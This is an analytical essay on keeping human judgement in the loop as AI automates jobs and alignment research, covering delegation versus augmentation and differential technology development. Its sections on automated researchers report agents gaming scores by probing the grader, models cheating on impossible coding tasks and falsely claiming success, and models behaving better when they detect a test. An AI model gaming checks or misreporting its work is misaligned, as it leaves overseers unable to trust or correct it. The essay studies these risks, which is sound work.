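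In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more hopeful calculation. He argued that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and they become about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). This keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much output. If they want three times as much, the work needs 30 per cent of the people. In June, Amodei said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

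### Why tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) is the best-known argument that competition will push people out. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, a charity researcher who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

Branwen's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast by improving its algorithm, but a rival without that person can. As the algorithm improves, the gain from removing her grows, until it may justify replacing her with an AI that is worse in many other respects. Customers also tend to want results more than advice, just as someone who looks up directions would usually rather already be at the destination.

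He also argued that agency makes a system better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source will learn more from the same effort than one that processes whatever it receives. Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and should never perform worse, as long as it has learned when acting doesn't help. But the proof covers only performance, and much of the danger people worry about comes from agents that are wrong about when to hold back.

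The economic argument has held up well in programming, where the leading products went from suggesting lines of code to working unattended in about four years. The argument about thinking took longer to look right. For several years after 2016, many of the biggest advances came from models that had only learned to predict text, and the most popular product built on them was a chat assistant. Today's systems choose what to search for, when to run code and how long to reason, much as Branwen expected. He acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow agents down, but thought the pressure toward them would always be there.

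Competition can also produce an outcome that no competitor wants. Suppose two firms sell reviews of medical evidence, and both would prefer to have a doctor check each one. If customers can't tell how carefully the reviews are checked, a firm that drops the doctor's check can charge less, and the other has to follow or lose business. They may end up with the same customers and worse reviews. Neither firm can prevent this alone, but a rule requiring both to keep the check could.

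### How long do teams stay ahead?

*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) divides a field's history into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, human-AI teams outperform both people and AI working alone. In the AI period, AI alone does about as well as the teams, and the human contribution is negligible or harmful. Fields move at different speeds, and some may never reach the last period. In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar thought that global supply chains had been in a cyborg period for decades, that programming was in one, and that chess had already left its cyborg period.

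One commenter suggested telling the periods apart by how a $1,000 project budget should be divided between people and AI to get the best result. In the human period, all of it should go to people, and in the cyborg period, some should go to each. In the AI period, moving even one dollar from AI to people makes the result worse. This is a stricter test than asking whether a person can still help, because the person has to improve the result more than the same money spent on AI would.

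Kulveit and Hadshar claim that cyborg periods may be short but pivotal. During them, people can achieve more than ever before, know more about what very advanced AI will be like, and probably still make the main decisions about how to use it. Once AI is clearly more powerful, it may be too late to change course. This reasoning is plausible, but it only shows that the stakes are high. They acknowledge that people could also use the extra power unwisely or to increase the risks.

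Mathematics shows how short these periods can be. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the time limit (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*).

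On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts of new results, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and each result took about three hours of computing on average (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, less than most mathematicians earn in a week.

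Almost none of these results needed a person between the question and the proof. By the $1,000 test, finding proofs of this kind has probably entered the AI period, only about two years after experts had to prepare competition problems for a machine. But the model made progress on only about 9 per cent of the problems, and nobody has compared it with mathematicians using the same model, who might have solved many of the other 3,600. Mathematics could therefore be in the AI period for some problems and the cyborg period for others.

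People also chose the problems, and they still have to check the results. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, but someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Machine checking removes much of the slow human work that limits other fields. The doctor has no equivalent of Lean for deciding which trials to trust, so she may keep her part of the work for longer.

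### In charge on paper

People can keep a job after automation has removed most of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is often the hardest part of the job, and the operator no longer gets the practice it requires. Watching is difficult too, because even motivated people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no easy way to tell when a decision is wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training operators, though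 it is hard to persuade an employer of this if they automated to save money.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI that helps find precancerous growths, the share of examinations without AI in which experienced doctors found such growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Margondai and colleagues treat this as early and contested evidence. The study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

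The evidence from aviation is better established. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a supervisor needs. However, reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematics. Generative AI might be different because it takes over composing an argument as well as doing the arithmetic, but so far this is only a hypothesis.

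A profession can also lose its skills if it stops training beginners, even if no individual gets worse. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires at Anthropic. Hochstein worries that an industry without junior engineers will eventually have no senior ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing.

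Someone who has lost control to a machine may still get the blame when it fails. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when braking was necessary. She had been looking away from the road, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

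"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the same process on the scale of a society. It argues that people's losses of influence reinforce each other. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that need fewer workers can spend their profits on lobbying for favourable rules, and AI-made media can make the change seem normal. People could keep the right to vote throughout, just as the doctor could keep the right to sign. This forecast is based on incentives and history, and its most doubtful assumption is that voters won't use their remaining legal power in time.

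### What keeps people in

Liability can be one reason to keep people in the work, because it can make an organisation pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. If the hospital had to pay $20,000 for each mistake instead of $2,000, the doctor's $80 check would again be worth its cost, even with an AI that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. But liability also gives the organisation a reason to remove a person who adds more mistakes than she catches.

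The law can also require oversight directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Such a rule eases competitive pressure because it binds every company selling in that market. However, an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even once the duties apply, people who can intervene may not do so. Testers in Anthropic's permission experiment refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, although they could have refused them all.

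Many people also prefer to stay involved. In its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) divides conversations into collaborative ones, where the user learns something, gets feedback or works through a task in several rounds, and delegated ones, where the user hands over a task with little further input.

| Conversations on Claude.ai | Collaborative | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
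| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

November's reversal shows that delegation doesn't rise steadily. But these figures are a year old, and they count a three-message chat the same as an afternoon's work. They also leave out businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and those businesses mostly delegate.

The product people use may affect how involved they stay in the work as much as their preferences do. When Anthropic compared similar requests for blog posts and articles for the June 2026 edition, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. In a survey of about 9,700 regular users for the same edition, over half hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work in the future, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts. These hopes are compatible,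 though people may disagree about which parts are tedious.

Employers also need people who know things that AI does not. When the survey asked what AI would never be able to do, people most often mentioned tasks that depend on judgement and on understanding the context. Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory similarly said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, so human direction is worth more there. This advantage is likely to weaken as models improve, and some of it depends on what the AI can see. Anthropic's staff study describes a workplace full of AI where private work, done in unlogged meetings and direct messages, is discouraged. People who write everything down for their agents give up some of the knowledge that employers needed them for.

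AI company leaders publicly disagree about how much control to hand over to AI. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping humans in charge. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished between AI completing a task, such as driving a car, and AI governing society, which he said should stay subject to democratic processes.

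Most people would probably accept that distinction, but the four pressures act on one task at a time. A hospital might let an AI screen abstracts because it is faster, then decide which trials to exclude because it is more accurate, then weigh the evidence because other hospitals already allow it. Each step can be reasonable, but the people who still set the hospital's policy would be relying on reviews that nobody there could check.

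## Can AI speed up alignment research while people keep the judgement?

The two broad plans for using AI to speed up alignment research are delegation, in which AI systems do the research and people supervise them, and augmentation, in which people do the research and use AI for parts of it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) is an early and influential plan for delegating alignment research to AI. OpenAI wanted to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and then use it to align its successors. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work. The plan relies on the belief that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. OpenAI admitted that even the least capable model able to help might be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned.

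Four years later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI intends people to supervise it, but doesn't yet know how to get safely from this system to AI that fully improves itself.

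Delegating alignment research to AI has to start with an AI researcher that is already trustworthy, because each generation helps to certify the next. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence in which one agent helps people gather evidence that its successor is safe, the successor does the same for the next, and so on. Suppose each assessment has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

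Augmentation requires less trust in the AI, because a researcher can rerun its experiment or have a program verify its proof. But she can't tell from its output whether it left out a paper or withheld its best idea. Augmentation is also slower, since by Amdahl's law the part of the work she does herself limits how much AI can speed up the whole project.

That slowness is the main argument for delegation. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith fears that once AI greatly speeds up the development of more powerful AI, safety work that depends on "slow, scarce humans" will not keep up. He therefore wants AI that matches the best human experts at every part of alignment research. He points out that such an AI would not by itself make people obsolete, because they could still check its work.

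### What automated researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a central alignment problem, which is how people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model played the supervisor and a stronger one the student. The agents had to find a way of training the student on the weak model's unreliable answers. Their score was:

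gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent, and a student trained on correct answers 80 per cent, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit unlimited answers and see the score each time, so part of their lead may come from repeated attempts at the same test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

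The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They worked out the correct answers to some test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures in small open models. The agents' best methods closed much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one for some failures and less for others, ranging from 26 per cent for sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief) to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). These methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models.

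Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure.

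Chen and colleagues gave five agents different ideas from researchers, and the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction. This result is more worrying for augmentation. Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different, loosely described direction helped a lot, because otherwise the agents all converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on a newer model and began with a shared survey of earlier research, so human starting points may be losing their value for problems of this kind.

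In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

Both experiments come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In both, people chose the problem, defined success and designed the safeguards against cheating. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good tests. Understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing those methods would have, which supports OpenAI's 2022 belief for this kind of problem.

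### One project, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes an assistant less sycophantic. AI can now help with every step of her project, but she can check its work on some steps much more easily than on others.

| Step | What AI does in 2026 | How she can check it | What is lost if she stops doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Suggests questions, but does little of the high-level planning | No quick check | Noticing a danger that no test measures |
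| Searching | Finds and summarises earlier work | Open the papers and search separately for gaps | Knowing what the field has neglected |
| Forming hypotheses | Proposes methods by the hundred | Test them | Ideas from outside the dominant literature |
| Coding | Writes most of the code | Run tests and read the crucial parts | Spotting a detail that spoils the experiment |
| Running experiments | Starts, monitors and repairs runs | Read the logs and repeat the run | Seeing oddities that never reach the write-up |
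| Interpreting | Analyses and explains the results | Test rival explanations on new data | Suspecting that a good score came from a shortcut |
| Judging whether it matters | Drafts an assessment | Argue about it with other experts | Deciding how much evidence is enough |

A poor literature search can limit all the work that follows. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy followed the same approach from a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29 per cent, though this was tried only once. If the survey had missed a better approach, someone who read only the finished methods would probably not have noticed.

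Even coding, which looks easy to check, involves small decisions that affect what a result means. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". The code would run without errors, but the model being tested could infer from the name that this is a test, and might then behave better than usual. A human researcher is unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

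OpenAI's figures suggest that people still direct much of the work. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Among the tasks they completed successfully, over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents have made more difference to running experiments. Attendance declined at several sessions held to help researchers fix technical problems, and one team has since stopped holding them.

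AI can also help people interpret results without doing it for them. Anthropic compared how its teams use Claude and found that alignment and safety staff had it build visualizations of their data. Researchers still have to decide what the patterns in a visualization mean, when they may be tempted to simply agree with a written conclusion.

### Work that has no quick test

The steps that AI speeds up most may not be the ones that hold alignment research back. One alignment researcher argued in 2023 that coding an experiment took hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. Researchers spent much of that time turning a vague idea into a definition precise enough to measure or prove things about. A proof checker can show that a definition doesn't give the desired result, but not how close it came.

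The same researcher thought that most people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment had never worked on its hard problems, and so would speed up the wrong things. The researcher compared them to founders who sell laboratory tools to biologists without ever having worked in a laboratory. Good tools, the researcher thought, might double the speed of research, or at best multiply it by five to ten. The researcher advised doing alignment research first, then building a tool for one person or a handful of people. A promising place to start would be things that experts keep track of in their heads, such as the concrete example they picture while working through mathematics.

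One tool-builder replied that they mostly agreed, and had already taken six months away from tools to gain research experience. Another commenter thought experience mattered less, since general tools such as Google Scholar help people in many fields. But they couldn't think of any product that had tripled anyone's research output, and suggested that a good test of such claims is whether you would rather work nine hours without the tool or three hours with it. Others defended the random ideas that people get from programs like Loom. The researcher objected that almost all such ideas ignore what is already known about the problem, so someone has to sort through them.

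Carlsmith's essay explains why this sorting is difficult. He groups research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can compare a theory with experiments or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it. This group includes much philosophy and some alignment research, such as identifying new ways in which AI could become dangerous or deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong in this group because it made predictions that others could test.

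When people can't test a piece of work, they can still consider who produced it and how. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can ask whether its authors are respected and whether other physicists reviewed it. A researcher usually has good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. She may have much less reason to believe this of an AI, so she has to rely more on the work itself, even though it is hard to judge.

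Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that this could work without major conceptual breakthroughs, though he considers failure plausible.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, even about AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone. They argue that testable alignment research depends on judgements that nobody can test. A benchmark can measure whether a model is honest on the benchmark, but someone has to judge how well that result predicts its honesty when the stakes are real. In physics, later experiments tend to expose errors in such judgements, but alignment researchers may discover an error only after a laboratory has released a dangerous system.

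They also worry that people may overlook shared errors when they combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10 per cent. Agents that share the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

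The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI that does well on research people can check will do equally well on research they can't. The experiments with agents are good evidence for Carlsmith's optimism about testable research, but they can't settle this question because the researchers chose problems whose results could be scored.

### When does checking become a formality?

Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation in which agents come up with research ideas and measures of success, and increasingly write safety assessments. People evaluate the results and decide where resources go, as a research funder would. The agents would make most of the important judgements, even though people would officially be in charge.

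The amount of research could push people into this role before anyone decides that they should take it. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week and one paper in ten contains a serious error. With ten papers, she can spend four hours on each and might catch 80 per cent of the errors, so one gets past her about every five weeks. With a hundred papers, she has 24 minutes for each. If she then catches only 30 per cent, seven errors get past her every week. The agents produce ten times as much research, but 35 times as many errors go undetected. (The numbers are invented.)

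If developers reward an AI for research that human reviewers approve, its mistakes will increasingly be the kind that reviewers miss. Many mistakes are still easy to catch, though. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts.

To keep their agents' work understandable, Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper about its method before seeing the results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. But the agents produced 1,601 methods, and spending 15 minutes on each paper would take one person about ten 40-hour weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore checked the code for cheating, which it confirmed in 2.4 per cent of cases. The true rate may be higher, since the checker was the same model as the agents and could have the same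 blind spots. They also warn that an agent that optimised harder for a high score might hide its cheating better.

Human judgement can also rest on very little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to AI might go well at first and make people complacent, leaving little margin for error if it suddenly started to fail.

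A laboratory could test whether its reviewers are still exercising judgement by planting errors in the work they review. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. If reviewers approve the flawed papers about as often as the sound ones, they have in effect handed the judgement to the AI, even if a person still signs every safety assessment.

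## Can augmentation tools be developed ahead of autonomous agents?

Tools that support people's judgement are of little use if they arrive after the agents that replace it. Some researchers therefore try to influence which arrives first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach differential technological development, or differential development for short. He doubted that any ban could be tight enough to stop a profitable technology, but he thought people could change how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they appear. He wanted to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he would promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

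Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to knowledge in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They defined differential intellectual progress as prioritizing progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. In AI, this means solving the scientific and philosophical problems of safety before anyone can build a superhuman system.

Bostrom counted intelligence augmentation among the technologies most worth promoting, because smarter people could deal better with many threats. He granted that it would also help evil people pursue their ambitions, but thought it was worthwhile on balance. He recommended developing superintelligence early for much the same reason, so he was not offering augmentation as an alternative to AI.

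Safety depends on whether researchers learn to control dangerous agents before companies can build them. Suppose researchers will know how to control such agents in 9.5 years, and companies will be able to build them in 10. If a new research tool saves the safety researchers two years and the agent builders three, companies will be able to build dangerous agents half a year before researchers know how to control them.

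| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods ready | 9.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Dangerous agents ready | 10 years | 7 years |
| Safety's lead | 6 months | −6 months |

Safety research finishes sooner but is now too late. In general:

new lead = old lead + time saved on safety − time saved on agents

Bostrom considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them. But a tool that doubled the speed of both safety and capabilities research would cut safety's lead from six months to three. Lawmakers would work no faster than before, but would have five years to prepare instead of ten.

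### The programmes

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists applications that could reduce threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking tools, would help people understand what is happening. Others would help them reach agreements, for instance by negotiating on their behalf or verifying treaties. A third group would address particular dangers through safety research, information security and the detection of new pandemics.

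Forethought expects companies to build most valuable applications eventually. It thinks extra effort might bring a lucrative one forward by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Tools for thought may be among the neglected ones, if Matuschak and Nielsen are right that companies underinvest in ideas their rivals can copy. A few months could be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it addresses. Forethought suggested that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications.

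Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technology in general, but especially technology that helps people defend themselves. He also wants this development to be decentralised and democratic, partly because of the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, is more restrictive in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). He wants to prevent anyone from building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. He would build "Tool AI" instead, which could include a program that reads brain scans better than any doctor but does nothing else. The essay's website proposes tracking the computing power that AI systems use,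 capping it by law and in hardware, and making developers strictly liable for the riskiest systems.

Only Aguirre's programme comes close to making augmentation a general rule. Forethought's list includes automated alignment research and AI systems that enforce parts of treaties, and machines might make most of the choices in both. An automatic screen for dangerous viruses fits Buterin's programme well, but it doesn't improve anyone's thinking.

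The programmes also differ on whether to slow anything down. In the example above, delaying dangerous agents by a year helps safety as much as finishing safety research a year earlier. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, prefer speeding up good applications because it is easier and antagonises fewer people. One group can build a useful tool without anyone's agreement, whereas if some developers decline to build a dangerous one, others may build it instead. This is a good reason to start with tools, but agent builders don't need anyone's agreement either, and they have far more money.

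### The economists' case

Some economists reach a similar position by looking at wages and bargaining power. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers, companies and governments all have excessive incentives to build AI that imitates people. Such AI replaces workers, who then lose the bargaining power they had because they were needed. AI that lets people do new things can create at least as much wealth, and people keep a claim to a share of it. Brynjolfsson's trap is a society in which people without power have no way to improve their position. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome in their account of gradual disempowerment.

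In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson described tools that would let nurses, teachers and electricians take on more expert work. They didn't expect the private sector to prioritize these tools, so they asked for public research money, equal taxes on workers and machines, and government specialists to advise publicly funded schools and clinics on what to buy.

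The economists' case doesn't depend on AI having dangerous goals, so it could attract people who find an AI takeover far-fetched. But a tool that made every developer of autonomous agents more productive and better paid would be a success by the economists' standard, even if it brought dangerous agents closer.

### What exists so far

Little money seems to have gone specifically into these programmes. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks on tools for understanding complex situations and coordinating. According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, but it is uncertain whether there will be another fellowship. 80,000 Hours reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme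 inspired by Buterin's first essay on the subject.

Forethought followed its list with a series of design sketches in February 2026. One tool would let people explore the likely consequences of a decision before making it. By then, programmers had already been able for nine months to assign a task to an agent and leave it to work on its own. In programming, at least, the question is now whether better tools can arrive before more powerful agents.

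Community Notes, a tool on the social network X, already reaches a large public. It lets users attach context to misleading posts, and shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposed that AI should write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. X began testing AI writers that July. This approach uses AI for speed and leaves the final judgement to many people with different views, which protects against slanted options better than having one doctor choose among five drafts. Its weakness is the supply of raters, since AI can write notes much faster than people can read them.

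### Levers for changing the order

Research funding can speed up a chosen application, but it may not favour augmentation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the entries found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. Better language models probably explain some of this success. DARPA's funding strengthened software defence, but it did so by paying for better autonomous agents.

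Benchmarks can steer private effort too. Forethought points out that a good test gives developers a target and lets them train on the results automatically. Most AI benchmarks test a model alone, which rewards developers for building models that work without people. Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations" in 2025, in which people and AI solve the tasks together. The team's score would have to be compared with the score the AI gets alone, because otherwise a model that made no use of its human partner could rank first. Such tests are also slow and expensive because they need new people each time, so developers would be tempted to replace the people with simulated users.

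The United States currently taxes labour more heavily than machines. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective tax rate was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent on labour, but only about 5 per cent on equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a job costs $100,000 before tax if people do it and $110,000 if software does. With taxes of 30 and 5 per cent, the employer pays $130,000 for the people and $115,500 for the software, so it chooses the software even though the software uses more resources.

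It is less clear that changing tax rates would favour augmentation. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), by E. Mark Curtis and colleagues, found that American manufacturing plants which benefited from a tax break for equipment bought more of it and also employed more people. Cheaper equipment had evidently helped those plants expand. A tax on software would fall on both programs that help doctors and programs that replace them, because an accountant can't tell them apart.

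Liability can slow a technology considerably. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened when American suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell sharply, even though many implants are useful. Aguirre tries to avoid this kind of damage by reserving the strictest liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Companies would then have a reason to leave out one of these three properties, and autonomy might be the easiest to give up.

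Government purchasing could encourage the development of augmentation tools in medicine and education, where governments pay for much of the work. A public health service might buy only review tools that have made doctors more accurate in a trial and that let them trace every excluded study. Nobody seems to have shown that such a rule changes what AI companies build, and it would have less influence if the market outside the public sector were larger.

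### The same tools help agent builders

The main objection to this approach is that better tools for thinking help whoever uses them. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus called this the weakest part of their plan. They expected almost any tool they made for alignment researchers to be useful to capabilities researchers, who try to make AI more powerful.

AI tools may help capabilities research more than alignment research. Kees and janus described capabilities research as more empirical, with faster feedback and more trial and error, and today's AI is most useful for that kind of work. Suppose that running experiments takes up 6 of the 10 years needed to build dangerous agents, but only 4 of the 9.5 needed to make them safe. A tool that halves the time spent on experiments then saves the agent builders three years and the safety researchers two, as in the table above, even if nobody misuses it.

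A second danger is that developers will use records of people steering a tool to train agents that could replace those people. For *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI recorded about 6,000 cases of people answering questions with a simple web browser, including their searches and the passages they quoted. It trained GPT-3 to imitate them, then improved the model using people's comparisons of its answers. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time.

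Kees and janus saw this danger, but their long-term plan still included using data from cyborgs to tune models to their operators. Forethought goes further and recommends collecting researchers' working notes and conversations to speed up the automation of their fields. The two programmes disagree about the goal. These records are valuable if automated alignment research is the best hope of keeping up with AI, but they also help to make people unnecessary, which is a problem if people need to remain the source of direction.

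### Can the benefits be kept on one side?

Kees and janus suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup. If that was not enough, they would keep the code secret, restrict access and, as a last resort, abandon the project. Even temporary barriers can help. In the example, a tool that saves safety researchers two years improves their lead as long as agent builders save less than two. If delaying a leak cut the builders' saving from three years to one and a half, the researchers' lead would grow from six months to a year.

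However, Kees and janus expected the barriers to fail more often for better tools, since a very useful tool attracts imitators. The leading AI companies also employ both kinds of researcher, often using the same models, so a tool developed inside one of them would be hard to restrict to one kind. Secrecy also hurts the tool's makers, because with fewer users they will be slower to notice if it doesn't work.

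A tool that is useful only for safety would avoid the problem. Kees and janus hoped to find one by studying how alignment and capabilities research differ. Alignment involves more philosophical argument, for example, so a program that exposes hidden assumptions in an essay might help alignment researchers more. But they admitted that people who progress mainly by trial and error might also gain a great deal from thinking more clearly. They named no tool that was clearly useful only for safety.

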